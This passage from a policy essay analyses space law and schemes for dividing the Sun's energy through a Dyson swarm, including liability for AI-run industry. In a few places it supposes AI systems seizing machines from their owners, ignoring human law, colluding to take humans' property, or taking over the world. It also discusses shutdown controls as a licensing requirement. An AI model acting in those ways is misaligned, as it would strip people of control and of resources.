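No rule limits collecting sunlight in space. The Outer Space Treaty does not mention sunlight, and every satellite with solar panels already collects some under the freedom of use in Article I.

A critic could reply that orbits around the Sun are part of outer space, so a swarm that filled them would appropriate space "by means of use or occupation". This objection is reasonable for a complete swarm, which leaves little light or room for anyone else, but much weaker for a partial one, whose collectors keep moving and leave most of the light free.

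Article IX is more useful. It would require an owner who expected to shade another country's collectors to consult that country first, because the shade would interfere with that country's use of space, but the owner could still go ahead after the talks.

Article IX applies less clearly to shading the Earth. Its duty to consult concerns interference with space activities, so it does not clearly cover harm to farms and forests. The article also requires states to avoid harming the Earth's environment, but only through "the introduction of extraterrestrial matter", which does not include casting a shadow. Its general duty of due regard still applies. Article VII, which makes the launching state liable for damage its space objects cause on Earth, might apply too, but nobody has tested whether a lost harvest counts as damage caused by a collector tens of millions of kilometres away.

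Rules based on harm would take effect late. A swarm of solar collectors intercepting 0.1% of the Sun's light would dim the sunlight reaching Earth by about as much as it varies over the Sun's normal eleven-year cycle. Countries would struggle to prove that they had lost anything, yet the swarm's owner would already have billions of times the world's present energy supply.

Governments can share out things that aren't territory, such as radio frequencies. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, administers a binding treaty on radio frequencies and the satellite orbits that go with them. Its constitution treats both as limited natural resources to which countries should have equitable access. In November 2026 its members adopted their first top-level resolution on lunar communications, which China, Russia and Brazil had proposed. Ten countries have filed plans to use frequencies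 on or around the Moon, according to IT-Online's *ITU sets sights on the Moon* (2026).

The ITU's rules would apply to a Dyson swarm collector that beamed power to Mercury as microwaves, which are radio waves, but not to one that used a laser, because the rules only cover frequencies well below that of visible light. Neither collector would need the ITU's permission to collect sunlight.

### Whether seizing power with a swarm is legal

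Jordan Stone writes in *3 stages of competition for the long term future* that "it's completely legal to power grab with a Dyson swarm". He argues that each step has a precedent. NASA's Parker Solar Probe already collects energy in orbit around the Sun, and nobody has objected. Companies including AstroForge and Karman+ have raised tens of millions of dollars to mine asteroids, which American law allows. Japan's Hayabusa2 and America's OSIRIS-REx missions brought back asteroid material, which their space agencies treated as their own with little protest.

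The two missions are real precedents, but they returned only about 127 grams between them, and they did so for science, which Article I specifically protects. Mercury has more than 10²⁴ times as much mass. Governments have let space agencies keep these samples, but they have not agreed that a company may keep a planet, and the ownership of commercially mined material is still in dispute at the UN.

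Stone's claim also depends on what a power grab involves. Article III applies international law to space, including the UN Charter, which prohibits the threat or use of force against other states. The European Union repeated this view in August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space*. An owner who destroyed a rival's collectors, or threatened to darken a country that disobeyed, would therefore break the law. A 1977 convention also bans hostile changes to the natural environment of Earth or space when the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe.

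Article IV forbids weapons tests and military bases on celestial bodies, but in open space it forbids only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, a term it does not define. A swarm's power beams might qualify if they could burn cities, but their owner would say they were for transmitting power.

Stone is therefore right about the part that matters most in a race, because a company with a government licence could probably keep adding collectors until it had thousands of times more energy than everyone else, without breaking any clear rule. The law would forbid it to use that energy for coercion, but by then other countries would be too weak to enforce the ban.

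### When an AI system runs the operation

The treaty contains nothing about AI or any machine that makes its own decisions. It assigns duties to states, and an AI system cannot join it or pay compensation under it. By implication, whatever an AI does while running a licensed mine is part of the licensing state's activities, and the state would be responsible even if no human had made the decision.

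Damage on Earth is the simplest case. Article VII makes a launching state liable for damage its object causes, regardless of who controls it, and the 1972 Liability Convention removes the need to prove fault if the damage is on the ground. If part of an AI-run factory fell on a city, the launching state would owe compensation.

Compensation for damage in space is harder to win. The 1972 convention requires the victim to show that the launching state, or "persons for whom it is responsible", was at fault, and an AI system is not a person. If an AI steering one swarm made a bad choice and wrecked part of another, the second owner's government would have to trace that choice to a human failing, such as poor testing or a careless licence. That could be impossible to prove if even the developers did not know why the system had acted as it did.

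The AI developer's country might also escape liability. If a Luxembourg company used an American AI model to run a factory launched from India, India would be liable as the place of launch and Luxembourg would be responsible for its company, but supplying the model would not make the United States a launching state. The rule is even harder to apply to self-replicating machines, because a collector might come from a factory ten generations removed from the one launched from Earth. Article VII partly covers this case. It applies to any state "from whose territory or facility" an object is launched, so a state that owned the mass driver would be liable for objects launched from it.

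The most demanding duty is the "continuing supervision" required by Article VI. No official could follow billions of collectors, so a government would probably use other AI systems to watch them, which the treaty does not forbid. But a government that could not stop the machines would struggle to argue that it was supervising them, so Article VI gives regulators a basis for requiring a working shutdown control before they license a self-replicating factory.

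Article VIII gives jurisdiction over an orbiting computer to the state that registers it, so the JURIST commentary *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) overstates the problem when it warns that AI hardware in orbit is entering a legal vacuum. The greater danger is that owners will register their computers in states with lax rules, as shipowners do with their vessels. Lawyers have not settled these issues even for today's satellites. The International Institute of Space Law's *2026 Annual Space Law Symposium Main Points* (2026) lists supervision and the attribution of liability among the important questions raised by the growing number of satellites.

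If an AI took the machines from their owner, the state that registered them would still legally have jurisdiction over them and liability for the damage they caused. But it could not exercise that jurisdiction, and it might have no economy left to pay for the damage.

### Enforcement

The treaty created no court or police force. A state that suffers damage can negotiate, complain at the UN or retaliate. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada asked for about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to pay C$3 million. Compensation is easier to get when the sum is small and both governments expect to keep dealing with each other.

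Violations would also be hard to detect. Article XII opens stations on celestial bodies to visitors from other member states, on a reciprocal basis and after reasonable notice. This would help inspectors on Mercury or a large asteroid, but it does not cover free-flying collectors. Under Article XI, states need to report their activities only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", so a secretive builder could withhold a lot.

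Any state can leave the treaty on one year's notice. A swarm that doubled every year would only double during that year, giving rivals some chance to respond, but one that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold. The leading state would probably not need to withdraw, since it could stay in and insist on interpretations that suited it. It could also ignore any new limit on the use of sunlight, because amendments bind only the states that accept them.

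The rules have held so far mostly because of a balance of power. The United States and the Soviet Union each benefited from the other's restraint, and each could retaliate if the other broke the agreement. A country whose AI-run industry had outgrown everyone else's would have much less to fear from retaliation. Stone accepts a version of this argument, since he thinks space governance matters mainly if neither an AI nor a small group takes over the world first.

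But the law could have a large effect before anyone reached that position. The first mines will need launch licences, radio frequencies and investors. Rowan points out that investors depend on a state to uphold their title, so governments could stop a project early by refusing to recognise that title. IDSA (2025), an Indian defence institute, judges that the treaty has largely ensured responsible conduct in space, although its bans do not cover weapons that only pass through space.

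### The seabed and Antarctica

Rival countries have agreed before to leave valuable places alone. Twelve of them, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, when seven had already claimed parts of the continent. The treaty let members inspect each other's stations and froze the existing claims, so that nothing a country did there while the treaty was in force could strengthen its claim. A similar rule in space would remove the legal benefit of arriving first, but the first to arrive would still have a physical advantage.

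In 1988 the Antarctic Treaty countries adopted a convention that would have allowed regulated mining. Australia and France then refused to ratify it, and in 1991 the members agreed to ban mining instead. The ban has no end date, although starting in 2048 members can ask for a review.

The deep seabed is a less encouraging precedent. A 1982 UN convention declared its minerals the common heritage of mankind, a phrase the Moon Agreement also uses, and created an authority to license miners and share the proceeds. Industrial countries objected to the terms, but most joined after a 1994 agreement softened them. This suggests that a system for sharing benefits can attract rich countries if it asks less of them than the Moon Agreement did. The United States never joined, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American law, bypassing the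 authority.

Neither the Antarctic nor the seabed regime has faced a test on the scale of a Dyson swarm. Mining under Antarctic ice would lose money, so members have given up little by banning it, and the seabed rules came under strain as the minerals became more attractive. Both cases suggest governments accept limits most easily when they have no profit to give up. Capturing the Sun's output is at least as far from being profitable today as Antarctic mining was in 1959.

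## Proposals for dividing the resources before anyone can take them

Several writers want governments to agree on who will get the Sun and other stars before anyone can reach them. Without such an agreement, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* predicts a rule of "seizers keepers", under which the first country or company to grab a resource keeps it indefinitely. Any other scheme must specify who receives what and who enforces it, and must give the strongest party a reason to agree.

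### Insurance against losing

As long as the outcome of a race for the Sun is uncertain, every competitor risks ending up with almost nothing, and an agreement to share would insure them all against that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resources to a 20% chance of having them all, because even a small share would be enormous. If eight billion people divided the Sun's output equally, each would get about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, more than 2,000 times the world's present energy supply. The agreement has to be made before one side wins, because the winner would no longer need the insurance.

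Suppose two rivals each have a 50% chance of winning, and the loser keeps only as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is r = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. If every doubling of resources is worth the same to them, the value of a share x is V(x) = log₂(x/r), the number of doublings above what the loser keeps.

| Arrangement | Logarithmic value (doublings) | Value in proportion to resources |
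|---|---|---|
| Certain defeat | 0 | almost 0 |
| Race with a 50% chance of winning | 15.5 | 50% |
| Guaranteed 1% | 24 | 1% |
| Guaranteed half | 30 | 50% |
| Certain victory | 31 | 100% |

For a rival that values each doubling of its resources equally, owning the whole Sun is only one doubling better than owning half of it. An equal split is therefore worth nearly twice as much as a race it has an even chance of winning. At those odds, it should accept any guaranteed share above one part in 47,000. It should refuse an equal split only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 97%.

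The argument fails for a party for which twice the resources are twice as good. Someone who wants the future to contain as many happy lives as possible might be like this, and so might an AI system with an open-ended goal. To such a party, a 50% chance of the whole Sun is worth as much as a guaranteed half, so any advantage makes racing more attractive than splitting. If two such rivals each believed they had a 60% chance of winning, both would refuse to split, although at least one would be overestimating its chance.

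Rivals might still settle if the race were dangerous. If it had a 10% chance of destroying everything, a rival would prefer racing to an equal split only if it thought it had more than a 56% chance of winning a race that avoided disaster. A deal is also easy when the two sides value resources differently. If one party has logarithmic values, both do better when it accepts 1% and the other takes 99% than when they race.

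None of this takes into account the fear of attack. The owner of half the Sun might have all the energy it wanted and still worry that the owner of the other half would attack.

### Restrictions before the first large mines

Forethought's proposals would mostly restrict what anyone can take and leave dividing the resources for later. Governments could ban some uses of space resources, require United Nations approval for others, or just agree on norms. Governments could also delay the restrictions until a trigger, such as the start of an intelligence explosion or the space economy reaching 1% the size of Earth's.

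The 1% trigger could take effect too early or too late. World output is about $100 trillion a year, so the threshold would be about $1 trillion. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* values the private space industry at just over $300 billion, and nobody has yet opened a mine in space. Growth in ordinary satellite services could therefore set off a rule meant for dismantling planets. Self-replicating industry that doubled every month could also pass the threshold and outgrow Earth's economy before governments had time to respond. A trigger based on the amount of power captured or mass mined would be more direct.

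National governments would have to enforce these restrictions through launch licences. The United States matters most because of SpaceX, but has so far been very permissive about private mining. Forethought thinks American and Chinese leaders might still agree to hold back, since people who already hold power have little reason to gamble on a new order. For example, each country could pledge to build only a certain amount of new power generation a year, and keep to that limit only while the other did the same. Spies would probably notice cheating. This works as long as both sides expect to keep dealing with each other, but much less well if one burst of growth could decide the contest, because the cheater would no longer have to fear retaliation.

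Countries may agree more easily about places farther away. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a new treaty could require broad international consent for missions beyond the solar system, and says this clause might attract little opposition. One reason, according to 80,000 Hours, is that any particular country is less likely than humanity as a whole to survive into the distant future, so governments should care less about what they would own then. They might use votes on distant stars to show goodwill. But this reasoning helps little with the Sun, which somebody might capture within decades, and it would not apply to an AI system that expected to last indefinitely.

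### The long reflection

Toby Ord proposed a longer pause, which he calls the long reflection, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Humanity would first bring the risk of destroying itself under control. It would then take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future was best. Until it had, it would avoid irreversible steps, and nobody would receive a share of the stars.

Waiting 10,000 years would put only about two millionths of the reachable universe out of range. Bostrom's argument for putting safety before speed implies that even a party that wanted as many galaxies as possible could accept that loss.

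Enforcing the pause would be much harder. Even a tiny part of a full swarm could power a steady stream of intergalactic probes, so one cheat could claim a large part of the universe while everyone else deliberated. 80,000 Hours adds that a worldwide agreement to reflect would be harder if separate groups had already settled beyond Earth. An authority able to stop every launch would have to watch every large power source in the solar system. Such an authority would resemble the strong central government that Robin Hanson fears could become totalitarian.

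A ban on interstellar probes would also leave the Sun's energy open to capture. Anyone who built a swarm of solar collectors during the reflection could later ignore the conclusions reached, so the pause would have to limit collectors too.

### Equal shares for every person

*Splitting the Sun Equally* sketches a scheme in which everyone has a legal right to the proceeds of a fraction of the Sun. A body similar to a state would distribute the proceeds as a basic income, much as Alaska pays its residents from oil revenue. The paper acknowledges that the scheme may require a single government for all of humanity.

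A right to income is weaker than ownership. People who live on payments funded by the Sun's energy would depend on the operator of the solar collectors to keep paying, and most could do nothing if it stopped. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* compares a basic income with two alternatives: a sovereign wealth fund, in which the state owns company shares for its citizens, and universal basic capital, in which each person owns shares directly. Either gives people more control than an income alone.

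The same idea extends to the stars. Dividing the reachable universe equally would give each person alive today about 250 billion stars, roughly as many as the Milky Way has. The main dispute is whether people should be able to sell their shares.

In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project wrote as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, the scenario's epilogue distributes claims to cosmic resources broadly and lets people trade them. The wealthy then buy up other people's galaxies, and a permanent underclass forms, although its members are rich by 2026 standards.

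The critic compares this to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when ordinary people received vouchers for shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply. Within a decade, control passed to a few owners. To prevent a repeat, the critic would ban people from selling their share of the resources, borrowing against it or leasing it for very long periods, as many countries ban the sale of organs. A ban would also block trades that benefit both sides. For example, someone who had no use for a distant galaxy could not exchange it for a better life on Earth.

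The critic argues that these shares are unlike luxury goods because more energy means more years of life. A person with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as a person with one. This is a reason to want equal shares, but it also weakens the insurance argument. If people value each extra year as much as the last, a share twice as large is worth twice as much to them, so they have less reason to prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble.

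A second suggestion is to allocate only part of the resources now. According to the critic, *AI 2040* considers releasing 10% immediately, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium. The critic would instead release everything within 1,000 light-years first and each further shell later. The first shell contains over ten million stars, or one for every several hundred people. This plan would leave nearly all the resources for later generations to allocate, if nobody settled the outer shells early.

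*AI 2040* also proposes reserving 10% of the resources for people who behaved altruistically. The critic thinks people could easily fake good behaviour to qualify, and that those who feared permanent poverty would concentrate on getting rich.

### Shares by existing wealth

By default, the people who own capital today may end up owning the galaxies. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) explains how this could happen without anyone seizing anything. While machines still need workers, the return on each machine falls and wages rise as the rich accumulate more machines, which limits how much inequality can grow. If robots could do all the work, this limit would disappear and nearly all income would go to the robots' owners.

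The starting distribution is very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, American incomes before redistribution score 0.42, wealth 0.75 and holdings of public stock well over 0.9. Richer families also tend to save more and earn higher returns. If two fortunes started equal and one grew 1% a year faster, it would be about 21,000 times as large as the other after 1,000 years. Trammell and Patel expect the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors to control all the galaxies.

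*If the stars were given out today* describes what would happen if the stars were distributed in proportion to present wealth. If the world's wealth is about $500 trillion, each dollar would entitle its owner to about four million stars. Somebody with one dollar would own more energy than any civilisation has ever used, but about a quarter of Americans have no wealth and would get nothing. Giving every living person one star would take only four trillionths of the total.

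*Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, asks why it should matter that one man has a nice apartment and another has the Andromeda galaxy, as long as the first can enjoy his life in peace. It accepts that wealth can turn into political power, which is the better reason to worry, because the owner of Andromeda might one day decide whether the man with the apartment is left in peace.

Trammell and Patel's remedy is a steep worldwide tax on capital. Owners can avoid a tax by moving their capital elsewhere, and fast growth would make this easier. If one of two countries raised its tax and investors put all their profits into the other, the other would hold twice as much capital after about a decade at a 5% return, but in less than a year at a 100% return. Trammell and Patel also expect owners to move capital into outer space, beyond any country's jurisdiction. Legally, the country that registered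 the capital would keep jurisdiction over it, but owners could choose a country with low taxes.

A more basic objection is that today's property rights may not survive. *On Owning Galaxies* rejects the idea that people will exchange OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies, and attributes it to a lack of imagination. *Dos Capital* asks why humans would keep owning the capital. If AI systems could hold property, they would probably invest it better than people and end up with nearly all of it. Existing wealth is the easiest basis for a deal with today's powerful people, but it would not protect them from a superintelligence that ignores human law.

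### Shares in the companies

Under the Windfall Clause, proposed by researchers at Oxford in 2020, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits, such as those above 1% of world output. A company that had promised half of its annual profits above $1 trillion would owe $4.5 trillion on profits of $10 trillion, or about $560 for each person on Earth. Signing costs a company little today because profits that large are unlikely, and it may improve the company's reputation. Courts would enforce the promise as a contract.

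The clause suits a company that sells AI services better than one that builds a Dyson swarm. A company whose machines made solar collectors for its own use might sell almost nothing and report little profit for decades, while gaining control of most of the Sun's energy.

Nick Bostrom's open global investment model, published in 2025, would let people invest directly in the developer. In one version, a publicly traded American company builds artificial general intelligence, and individuals and governments around the world buy shares with the protection of American law. The company raises money, the United States keeps its role as host, and foreign governments with a stake have less reason to sabotage the project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* similarly argues that countries outside such a project should benefit, so that they do not steal its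 models or start a reckless race.

Under Bostrom's model, anyone too poor to buy shares would get nothing unless a government bought some for them. Founders and early investors would gain the most, which critics consider unfair if those people made AI more dangerous by developing it. Shareholders also would not necessarily have control. At SpaceX, for example, Elon Musk probably holds a majority of the votes.

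| Scheme | Who receives what | Who enforces it | Why the strongest party might agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early restrictions | Nobody, until a later decision | Governments that license launches | It fears a rival might win |
| Long reflection | Nobody, until humanity decides | An authority that can stop every launch | Waiting costs little |
| Equal shares | Every person the same | A world government or binding treaty | A small share is already vast |
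| Shares by wealth | Owners of capital | Courts and states | It is already rich |
| Windfall Clause | Beneficiaries of a company's donations | Courts | Signing is cheap today |
| Open global investment | Anyone who buys shares | The company's home state | It needs money and foreign support |

### Rules that could lock in mistakes

The people who write the first rules may misunderstand what they are dividing. *How to Make the Future Better* points out that the Outer Space Treaty repeatedly refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", although those other bodies contain vastly more material than the Moon. Governments still work from that text nearly sixty years later. AI systems that enforced a treaty exactly as written could make a similar misjudgement last much longer.

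The essay therefore recommends that major new laws expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. A modern law could expire on a set date or after AI systems had carried out a certain amount of computation. The second option would bring the review forward if progress sped up. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Countries started negotiating permanent agreements five years later and brought them into force four years after that.

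But a temporary deal is poor insurance, because if it expired after one side had won the race, the winner would have no reason to renew it. A deal could instead guarantee every party a small share permanently and leave the rest open to review. With two rivals, a permanent 1% each would leave 98% of the Sun for later decisions, and would still give a rival with logarithmic values most of the benefit of an equal split.

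### Promises to a much weaker party

A winner with thousands of times more energy than everyone else could break its promise without fear of punishment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI might make such promises enforceable. Two countries could build a treaty into the systems that run their automated armies, or hand its enforcement to a "treaty bot" that neither could overrule. Each would have to verify that the other had installed the agreed instructions everywhere and kept no hidden forces. Nobody has shown how to do this with systems as capable as the ones the treaty would govern.

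The weaker parties have more leverage early on. *How to Make the Future Better* notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan hold important parts of the chip supply chain, and that democratic countries could build more chip factories and data centres to strengthen their position. The weaker parties could demand a share of physical control while the leader still needed them. If the leader handed over half of its new collectors after every doubling, instead of promising half of a finished swarm, its partners would always have something to defend themselves with, though the leader might refuse for that reason.

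Settlers leaving for other stars would have to take the means of enforcement with them. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes putting a superintelligent surveillance system on every probe. These systems could also check that settlers kept to their allotted stars. Whoever wrote the systems' instructions would gain enormous power, so the parties would need to agree on the instructions before the first launch.

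### Future people and AI systems

Nearly everyone affected by a division of the galaxies would be born after it. *How to Make the Future Better* asks whether equal shares should include future generations, and what should happen to people who do not want distant stars. It also asks whether owners may create beings that suffer terribly, and how many star systems should remain as nature reserves. It does not claim to have good answers. Staged allocation leaves something for later generations to claim, though they could not stop their ancestors from changing the plan.

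Most future beings may be digital, since software can copy itself much faster than people can have children. This is a problem for any rule that gives each person a share. If every copy received its own share, a digital person would have an incentive to copy itself, and after 33 doublings its copies would outnumber the eight billion people alive today. Counting all copies as one owner would remove that incentive, but copies that had lived separate lives for centuries would then have to split a single share. Giving AI systems nothing could exclude most of the beings with a moral claim to resources, if AI systems turn out to have one.

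*AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages would make humans safer, because both sides would gain far more from trade than from war. The argument is most convincing while AI systems still need people. Once they no longer do, *Dos Capital* warns, AI owners might respect one another's property and together take what humans had left.

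### The agreements of September 2026

The United States and China have begun talks that could in principle cover the division of space resources. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios and Reuters. The two governments planned another exchange by November. The reported terms do not mention space resources, although the full documents might. But the talks bring together the two countries most likely to need a bargain over the Sun, while neither can be sure of winning.

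Four days later, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it was voluntary and covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The reported terms do not divide anything in space either. SpaceX's AI company, xAI, was one of the signatories, but those terms do not limit what SpaceX may build in orbit or which resources it may take from the Moon and keep.
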